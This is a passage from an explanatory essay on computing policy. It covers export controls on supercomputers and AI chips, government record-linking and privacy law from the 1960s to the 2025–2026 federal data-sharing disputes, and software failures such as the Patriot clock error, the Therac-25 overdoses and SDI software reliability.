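| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | 7,500 to 10,000, protecting only the second |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 | None for either cluster |

The legal threshold at the time was 1,500, so the government was trying to control machines about a third as powerful as those buyers could get anyway.

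The table also shows how little time a correct threshold buys. Growth from 4,500 in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999 is about 33% a year. The time until uncontrollable machines reach a given military need is

years = ln(need ÷ uncontrollable performance) ÷ ln(1.33)

For the cluster at 7,000 this gives about a year and a half, and for the one at 10,000 about 2.8 years. New military uses could appear at higher speeds and reopen the gap, but better programs also reduce the calculation needed for uses at the bottom of the gap. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most of the uses they cared about were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000. They recommended reviewing the threshold every year.

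Clinton raised the limits in October 1995, largely on the basis of the Stanford study *Building on the Basics*. Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India could now buy machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, while military buyers there needed one for anything above 2,000. The seller had to judge which kind of buyer it was dealing with. Within two years Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American computers without licences, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to illegal exports. GAO reviewed the decision in 1998 and objected that the study had little hard evidence that such machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what the countries of concern could do with them. These criticisms are fair, though the study had to be completed in about three months. The limits kept rising, and by January 2002 the limit for these countries had reached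 190,000 Mtops.

A determined buyer could also get round a limit on single machines. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, classes a cluster of ordinary personal computers as a high-performance computer. India bought a Cray in 1986 on conditions that kept its scientists away from it, so they built their own supercomputer from chips sold on the open market. By 1992 it had 64 processors and could do 1.5 billion calculations a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a special-purpose machine that broke a DES encryption key in 56 hours. The machine would have been useless for designing a bomb, but speed limits on general-purpose computers did nothing to prevent its construction.

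### Two programmes of the 1980s

States also spent money to try to take the lead in computing. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored facts, with many processors working at once. The ministry feared that Japanese companies would keep following IBM, as they had for a long time. It spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel machines, but ordinary processors improved so fast that few companies wanted the specialized ones, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away.

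American officials and scientists feared that Japan would take over the computer industry as it had taken over consumer electronics. Partly in response, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a planner for naval battles. Its truck could follow roads slowly in good conditions, which was well short of what the Army needed. Its spending on parallel computers and chip design probably did more good. The American and Japanese governments were each responding to advances that the other country might make, but those advances did not happen.

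The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy than by leading the industry that makes it, and that states often worry too much about the industry. Japanese firms overtook American ones in world chip sales in 1986, yet Japan did not overtake the United States. Ding attributes this to American universities, which trained far more people who could put computers to use in banks, shops and factories. He finds a similar pattern in the earlier industrial revolutions.

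Ding's argument rests on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample, and the collapse of share and land prices after 1990 would have held Japan back whatever its computer policy. The argument also concerns economic power built up over decades. A government that wants one warhead design needs only one good computer and some skilled people, so a control on computers can matter for warhead design even if it does little to a rival's economy.

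### The controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began a new set of controls on advanced chips, aimed mainly at China. The agency in charge is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It scores a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in binary digits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training AI, did 312 trillion operations a second on 16-digit numbers:

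312 × 16 = 4,992

The US export rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia slowed the connection and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for that chip too, and Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars of inventory. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites this charge as a sign of how far the controls disrupted the market. BIS lifted the restriction in July, and the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

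In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The H200 scores about 15,800 on the performance measure used in the export controls, more than three times the 2022 limit. Under a rule issued in January 2026, the US government reviews license applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

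The new controls are better placed than the old ones to meet the third of Goodman and colleagues' conditions, that sellers can keep the product from the buyer. Dozens of companies made personal computers in 1995, but Nvidia alone had 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and three firms supply nearly all the fast memory. The United States could therefore restrict most of the world's supply by persuading a handful of companies and their governments. This concentration is also dangerous, because a war over Taiwan would cut off everyone's supply.

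But the score of a single chip is a poor measure of how much computing power a buyer can assemble. An H20 scores 2,368, so about seven of them match the score of one H100, the A100's successor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on officials being able to detect pooled weaker chips, diversion through third countries and rented computing, but provide no way to do so. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card sold in shops from 2022, scores about 5,300, high enough that the company had to make a slower version for China. Laws that regulate AI models above a set amount of training compute also have to keep pace with changes in computing.

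### Smuggled and rented chips

A typical smuggler sets up or recruits a little-known company in Southeast Asia, which orders servers as if for its own data centre and sends them on to China. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through such a company.

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power for AI. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The paper makes one estimate from chips that went missing outside China and another from the number of dealers inside China and how much each sold. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to be reassuring, though some of the same cases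 appear in both estimates.

Trade statistics independently support the claim that restricted chips are reaching China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, relying partly on private data that their firm sells. Their public evidence includes the average price of servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia, which was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

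Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal if the owner was not Chinese. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing to Alibaba and others. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of the computing Chinese AI developers use. In November 2026 researchers found signs of banned Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but legally rented chips could have left the same signs.

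A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such renting. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. The largest site has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American companies there are exempt.

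Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

### Have the chip controls worked?

Goodman and colleagues' test can be applied to AI by using the size of a training run instead of Mtops. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 300,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. That is equivalent to roughly 105,000 H100s, which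 would need almost nine months to complete the same run at the same efficiency.

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's is barely practical at Horinger, but one a third as large would fit into three months. Because the largest runs are growing fivefold a year, that threefold difference amounts to a lag of about eight months. This estimate leaves out the faults and weaker software of Chinese chips, which would lengthen the lag, and any bigger cluster of smuggled or rented chips, which would shorten it. It is consistent with the performance of Chinese models, which have trailed the best American ones by months rather than years.

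By Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This gap does not prove that export controls held China back, because American companies also have more money to spend. Six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Prices are better evidence that the controls matter. Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get enough chips legally.

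Critics of export controls reply that scarcity has taught Chinese developers to use limited computing power more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* describes how they adapted with permitted chips, more efficient models and better software. This has probably narrowed the gap, though a developer with both efficient methods and plenty of chips would still have an advantage. Weak enforcement is a more serious objection, because honest sellers bear the full cost of an expensive control even if it lets through a third of a rival's supply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) attributes weak enforcement to inefficient procedures and too little funding. It proposes checks that each have weaknesses but together would make smuggling slower and more expensive.

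The long-run worry is that China will build its own industry, as France and India did. It is trying, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. French and Indian engineers could buy American processors, or license the designs, and build computers around them. Huawei has to make the chips as well, without ASML's best chipmaking machines. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment may therefore affect how long the gap lasts more than the better-known controls on finished chips do.

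## Computer records and the power to watch people

Export controls keep fast computers from foreign governments, but they don't restrict how a government uses computers at home. In the 1960s, Americans began to worry that their own officials would use computers to keep track of everybody.

Paper files protect people partly because they are a nuisance to search. Each file is in one building and in one order, and anyone who wants to compare it with another has to pay a clerk to do it. A computer removes most of that cost, so facts that people gave for one purpose become easy to use for another. Suppose a hospital keeps a list of parking permits, an employer keeps a list of job applicants, and both use the same identity numbers:

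| File | Number | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital parking | 4417 | Cancer clinic, every Tuesday |
| Job applicants | 4417 | Ann Lee, accountant |

Neither file contains health information. But when they are joined on the number, the employer has reason to suspect that Ann Lee has cancer, though she may only be driving her mother there.

A clerk who compared each of 10,000 applications with each of 50,000 permits would make 500 million comparisons, which at one a second is about 70 years of work. Sorting both piles by number first would cut this to a few weeks, still more work than most employers would do. A large computer of the late 1960s could have matched the two piles in minutes.

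When records are easier to search, officials also search for more people. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, gives the early example of the National Driver Register. The register listed people who had lost their licences, so that a driver banned in Missouri could not get a new licence in Illinois undetected. Before it existed, a state had to write to all the others to check an applicant, and did so only in suspicious cases. With the register, most states found it easier to check every applicant, which the committee called "dragnet behavior". The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff cut to 500 probable ones. About a quarter of those were wrong, so around 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost their licences. At least one state put the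 whole burden of proof on the applicant.

Governments had already done far worse with punched cards. Holes in each card recorded facts about a person, and machines could sort the cards by any of those facts. In 1942 the US Census Bureau used cards from the 1940 census to show the Army where Japanese Americans lived, before the government interned about 120,000 people. In Nazi Germany, officials asked about Jewish grandparents in the 1939 census, and they processed censuses on machines from IBM's German subsidiary. In the Netherlands, the occupiers used a population register that recorded religion to find Jews, and about three quarters of the country's Jews died. Historians disagree about how much more the machines let officials do than ordinary card indexes would have. But in each country, people had given the government this information without knowing how officials would later use it.

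### The National Data Center

*Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the American controversy to a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale. In April 1965 the committee reported that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of data, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not find out what existed, although the public had paid for it. The committee proposed a national data center to preserve the data and make them available. Edgar Dunn, who reviewed the idea for the Bureau of the Budget, argued that being able to connect records in different files mattered more than collecting the tapes. A group led by the economist Carl Kaysen backed the plan in October 1966.

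The economists wanted statistics, and the plan's defenders insisted that the center would never release facts about a named person. But many useful statistics require joining files person by person. To find out whether a training course raises people's earnings, a computer has to match each trainee to a tax return, even if it prints only an average. A center that can do this can also compile a dossier on someone, and only its rules prevent it. The center would probably have held sensitive data, too. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), written for Congress, listed a feasible first collection of 5,300 reels of tape from the tax authorities, 1,900 of social security data, and about 1,200 of everything else.

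House and Senate subcommittees held hearings in 1966 and 1967. Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House inquiry, accepted that nobody planned to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as pressure grew to add more information. The writer Vance Packard told him that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". *The New York Times* warned of an "Orwellian nightmare".

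The proposal's supporters handled the controversy badly. Dunn wrote privately that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had set it off, and later admitted that his scant discussion of privacy was "a gigantic oversight". They did have reasonable arguments. The law had long kept census answers confidential, and Ruggles pointed out that central control could protect some files better than the agencies holding them did. In 1967 the Bureau of the Budget offered a sensible compromise, under which the center would hold only samples, so an official looking for a particular person would probably not find that person's records. But by then few members of Congress supported the proposal. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing it until someone had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 the Bureau's successor had stopped working on it.

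The hearings also drew attention to files that already existed. A Senate survey found that federal agencies held more than three billion records on individuals, many of them irrelevant to the agencies' work, and that some promises of confidentiality meant little in practice.

### The 1973 report and the Privacy Act

Most members of HEW's advisory committee felt no urgency when they first met in 1972. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, they concluded that it was becoming much easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect them. They proposed five principles of fair information practice, which Congress largely adopted for federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, and EDP Analyzer (1976), a trade journal, explained the new rules.

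| Principle of 1973 | What the 1974 Act did |
|---|---|
| Nobody may keep a secret system of personal records | Agencies must publish a notice of each system |
| People can find out what a record contains and how the keeper uses it | People can inspect and copy their records, and learn who else has seen them |
| People can stop a new use to which they have not consented | Agencies need consent to disclose a record, with a list of exceptions |
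| People can correct a record | People can have errors corrected |
| The keeper must make the data reliable and prevent misuse | Agencies must keep records accurate and secure, and people can sue over wilful violations |

The Act also required agencies to collect only information "relevant and necessary" to their work, and restricted records of how people used their rights to speech and religion. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal had forced President Nixon to resign and a whistleblower had exposed the Army's spying on civilians, so data banks were only one of its concerns.

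The third principle bears most directly on Ann Lee's parking permit, and the Act gave it the weakest protection. One exception lets an agency disclose a record for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. In 1977 HEW itself began comparing welfare rolls with the federal payroll to look for fraud, and officials treated the exchange as a routine use. The government had a good reason to look for fraud, but people on welfare had not agreed to the comparison, and most had done nothing to invite suspicion.

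The committee also wanted to discourage agencies from using the Social Security number as a universal identifier, because it makes separate files easy to link. It proposed giving people a legal right to refuse to provide their number unless Congress had specifically required it. Congress passed a limited version that exempted existing systems, and later added exceptions for taxes, welfare and driving licences.

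### Hesse and the German census

The West German state of Hesse had passed the world's first data protection law in October 1970. The law was narrower than the American Act because it covered only the computerised records of the state's public bodies, but it created an independent commissioner to supervise them. The commissioner also had to monitor whether computers were giving the state's administration an advantage over its parliament. Sweden followed in 1973 with a national law that required a licence for computer files on people, including files held by private companies.

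Americans usually have to discover a violation themselves, hire a lawyer and prove harm, whereas a privacy commissioner can inspect an office before anyone complains. This is a considerable advantage when the harm is hard to see, and the HEW committee noted that people may never discover that a record caused their trouble. Congress nevertheless declined to create a privacy agency (American Historical Association, 2025).

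German law went further in December 1983. The government had planned a census for that spring and wanted to let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers. Hundreds of citizens' groups called for a boycott, and many protesters recalled how the Nazis had used such records. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the parts of the census law that let authorities use the answers for administration. It also recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide how others use their personal data unless a clear law with a sufficient public purpose overrides them. The court reasoned that people who do not know what the state has recorded about them may stop going to meetings or joining groups. It also held that computers meant no personal data was trivial any more, since the importance of a fact depends on what someone can combine it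 with. The government held the census in 1987 under stricter rules.

### Were the critics wrong, or early?

By the early 1970s, researchers could check the critics' predictions against practice. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), a National Academy of Sciences study led by Westin and Baker, researchers visited 55 organisations that used computers, including police forces, banks and hospitals. They found less change than the critics had expected. Most organisations had moved their existing records onto computers and kept the same rules about what to collect and whom to share it with. The most sensitive material, such as a caseworker's opinions, often stayed on paper because it was expensive to type in and hard to code.

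This is good evidence about ordinary organisations but weaker evidence about secret ones, since the researchers could visit only places that let them in. The Privacy Act cannot explain the result, because Congress passed it two years later.

A master file on nearly every American would have been hard to build and slow to search. HEW's committee examined a health system on an Indian reservation that held about 3,500 characters on each patient. Storing the same amount on 200 million Americans would have taken 700 billion characters. A good tape held about 40 million characters, so the file would have filled 17,500 reels. One tape drive, taking about four minutes per reel, would have needed seven weeks to read the whole file once. The agencies had also stored their files in different formats, often without a reliable shared identifier. The committee therefore considered the prospect of a master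 file on nearly everybody "currently remote". The Census Bureau had told its advisers in 1967 that matching most government records was not yet possible.

Today 700 billion characters fit on a portable drive that costs less than a day's pay. The critics were right about how computers would change surveillance but wrong about how soon, and the obstacles that had reassured the experts were mostly temporary. The gradual expansion that worried Gallagher also didn't require a central machine. In 1968 *Look* magazine argued that agencies able to match one another's files already had a data center in practice.

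### Combining federal records in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove what he called information silos. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) required agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, to find waste and fraud. Agency heads had thirty days to withdraw or change guidance that hindered sharing. The order also called for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even if a private contractor held the data. Much as in 1965, the argument was that separate files are inefficient. This time, though, the officials wanted to act on individual cases, which Dunn and Ruggles had promised would never happen.

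The order applied only as far as existing law allowed, so the courts had to decide what the Privacy Act still prevented. Several of the first cases concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump had set up to cut spending and whose staff had gained access to records at many agencies. The results conflict. In March 2026 one judge let federal employees go ahead with a privacy claim (Bloomberg Government, *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward*, 2026), while another stopped a case about Treasury systems (Smith, *Treasury Scores Early Win In DOGE Data Sharing Suit*, 2026). In a third case, the judge found the access "inconsistent" with privacy law but said the outcome would depend on whether the DOGE workers were employees of the agencies concerned (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, 2026). This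 matters because the Act lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their work, and if hiring someone is enough to satisfy it, the Act does little to keep one agency's records from another.

*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes the data sharing, describes how it then spread from DOGE to immigration enforcement. The clearest example is SAVE, a system that Congress set up in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. A second order in March 2025 led the Department of Homeland Security to connect SAVE to Social Security records and let states search for many people at once. According to the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), a state uploads voters' names, birth dates or Social Security numbers, the Social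 Security Administration looks for matches, and SAVE either confirms that a voter is a citizen or asks for more information. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

In the lawsuit over SAVE, the government argued that only a small number of naturalised voters might have wrong citizenship data. But even a low error rate can produce many errors in a search this large. In a hypothetical example, a state checks 5 million voters, of whom 500 are not citizens, and the records are wrong for one citizen in 1,000. The system flags the 500 and about 5,000 citizens, so 91% of the people flagged are citizens. In practice, a quarter of the voters that SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). As with the driver register, people have to clear themselves of suspicion caused by somebody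 else's record.

On 22 June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the new system broke the Privacy Act and two other laws, and said that some states had used it to remove citizens from their voter rolls (CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*). An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September by six votes to three, so states can use the system while the appeal continues. The majority thought that a 1996 immigration law, which forbids restrictions on sharing citizenship information "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, probably overrides the Privacy Act. If the courts agree in the final judgment, then Congress made a large exception to the Act before computers were cheap enough for anyone to make full use of it.

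### What AI adds

All the searches described so far used numbers, names and dates in fixed columns. Letters, photographs and telephone calls were much harder to search, because somebody had to read, look at or listen to them. Even East Germany's secret police, with about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, could follow only some of the population closely.

AI also removes much of the work of listening to telephone calls. If 100 million people each talked on the telephone for ten minutes a day, they would produce about 17 million hours of speech, and 2 million people would each have to listen for eight hours a day to hear it all. Speech recognition software on one AI chip can transcribe at least a hundred times faster than people talk, so about 7,000 chips could keep up, using less than 1% of the computing power at the Colossus 2 data centre. A language model could then search the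 transcripts for a subject or an opinion. Encryption and the need for legal access to the calls would still be obstacles.

Face recognition also lets police link separate records by a person's face, as they could with an identification number. The HEW committee wanted people to be able to refuse to give such a number, but people cannot keep their faces from cameras in the same way. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, police have combined records from cameras, checkpoints and phones to choose people for investigation. In the United States, police have arrested several people because of false face recognition matches.

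There is less evidence of AI reading everything that the American government holds. Guariglia and Trujillo (2025), in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, feared a single database that officials could question through AI, but this was more a prediction than a finding. In September 2026 the White House opened America.gov, an AI-powered website, and ordered agencies to connect many of their services to it (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). The site is meant for convenience, as the National Data Center was meant for research. Whether it could be used to watch people depends on whether it keeps a record of each person's questions, and who can search that record.

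### What the law missed

Congress acted nine years after the first proposal, before anyone could have built the master file, though von Neumann had expected people to accept restrictions on a technology only after the disasters they feared had happened. Without the Act, the plaintiffs of 2025 and 2026 would have had a much weaker case.

The Act's largest omission was private companies. The HEW committee had wanted one code for every automated system, public or private. Lauer notes in *Database Panic* that the 1966 hearings had revealed how much credit bureaus knew about Americans. Congress regulated those bureaus in 1970 but left most other businesses alone. Holt argues in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* that by blocking the government's data center, legislators handed the role to corporations. That seems too strong, because the credit bureaus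 already existed and a government archive of statistics would hardly have stopped anyone from founding a search engine or a social network. Her other complaint, that the Act let people see their records but did little to limit collection, is more convincing. American agencies can now buy location records and other personal data from brokers, sometimes to avoid needing a warrant. The American Historical Association adds that weak privacy rules shaped AI, because developers trained it on the vast amounts of data that people had left on the internet.

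The Act's definitions also fit AI poorly. Most of its protections cover a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. That was how people searched files in 1974. If an official asks a language model to find every letter that criticises a policy, the answer may be a list of names, but the official has not searched by name, so it is unclear how far the Act would apply.

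## How software errors and attacks spread through connected systems

SAVE wrongly flagged voters because of bad records, but the system otherwise did what officials wanted. A mistake in the program itself is often harder to find. If many machines run that program or pass their results to one another, the mistake can also harm people who have never heard of the computer where it began.

### Why software fails differently from a bridge

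In software, a small error or change in input can cause a large change in output. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explained that traditional engineering relies on continuous functions, in which a small change in input always causes a small change in output. For example, a bolt 1% weaker than it should be makes a bridge only very slightly weaker, and engineers allow for this by making every part stronger than necessary. If the bridge holds at 10 tonnes and at 40, they can trust it at 25.

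Cell 3 of the payroll program sends the machine to cell 6 when an employee has no overtime. If the programmer types 1 instead of 6, the machine returns to cell 1 and repeats the same sums for that employee forever. The program still prints the right wages for anyone who worked more than 40 hours, so a test using timesheets from a busy week would not reveal the error. The whole payroll would stop when the program reached the first employee with a 38-hour week.

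Testing every case is rarely possible. The payroll program has four inputs, and if each can be any whole number from 0 to 9,999, there are 10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 317 years. Computer chips also have an enormous number of possible states, but Parnas pointed out that they consist mostly of copies of a few small circuits, which engineers can test completely. Programs have little such repetition.

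A backup protects less against software errors than against mechanical wear. Two pumps seldom wear out on the same day, but two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake when they get the same data.

### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery that should have intercepted it did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's computer, which had been running for about 100 hours.

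The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary notation 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer cut it off after 23 binary places, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. There are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

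A Scud flying at 3,750 miles an hour covers about 575 metres in that time. (GAO's own figure is 687 metres, which implies a somewhat faster missile.) To follow a target, the Patriot predicted where it would be next and ignored everything outside a small area around that point, called the range gate. The area moved further off the longer the computer ran:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
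|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud was outside the gate.

Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* traces the Patriot's failure to an incomplete repair of the clock error, which had been harmless for years. The clock error alone could not have caused the failure, because a prediction depends only on the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are 0.34 seconds slow, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. Programmers had recently added a more accurate way of converting the time, to handle fast missiles. They needed to add it in about half a dozen places in the program but missed some. The computer was therefore subtracting a slow reading from an accurate one, which left the full 0.34-second error.

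The Army could have prevented the failure without finding its cause, because turning the computer off and on would have reset the clock in about a minute and a half. On 11 February Israel had sent data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run the system for that long, since its designers had expected it to move every few hours to avoid detection. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Earlier delivery might not have saved the soldiers, because there were serious doubts, as Skeel added, about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

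### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines to hospitals in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the overdoses from lawsuits and government files.

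The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a metal cone in its path absorbed most of it. Without the cone, the full beam could kill the patient. On earlier models, independent circuits and mechanical locks kept the beam off when the parts were in the wrong position. AECL, the manufacturer, left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

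On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. Another part of the program had already begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it missed changes made during that time. The screen showed the right prescription, but the machine was still partly set for X-rays. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and reported that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The intercom was broken and the video screen unplugged, so she could not tell that the patient was hurt. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested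 that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the centre put the machine back into use. On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second man received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which took practice because the fault appeared only when they typed fast enough. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, and slower typists would never have triggered this fault.

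AECL's confidence in the machine made the danger worse. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company left out programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch that it could not show to be faulty. It then announced that its changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The physicist at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited this figure as a reason the staff had not suspected the machine when a patient there developed burns.

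The older Therac-20 had related software faults, but it had kept its hardware locks, and nobody was hurt. This is good evidence that an independent physical check gives more protection than an assurance about the code. However, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still fit.

Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit some condition the system will meet, rather than from coding mistakes. The designers of the Thule radar, for example, did not account for the moon.

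### Could anyone trust missile-defence software?

In June 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to stop nuclear missiles in flight. He had worked on military software for years and did not oppose weapons research, but like Borning he argued that software becomes reliable only through use, as people find and correct its faults. Programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to fix programs, and in Vietnam they had left notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. SDI's software would have to work in its first real battle, which might last half an hour. Its designers also could not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, or which satellites would survive the opening attack.

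Parnas did not think mathematical proof would solve the problem. The programs proved correct by then were under 500 lines long, while estimates for SDI's software started at 10 million. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that a much longer program, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. But nobody could have written a specification for SDI that was worth proving a program against, because what the software needed to do depended on what the enemy would do.

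The rest of the panel replied that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which concluded that programmers could write the software within several years if the designers chose the right structure. It criticised contractors who had planned the weapons first and left the software until the end. It recommended many small groups of satellites that could each fight with little help from the others, rather than one central system tracking every object. Close coordination, which mainly stopped two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20%. If the groups were largely independent, testers could judge the whole system from its parts, much as the Air Force did with its missiles. If a missile hits the target in 16 of 20 tests, about 80% of such missiles should hit in a war, since one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

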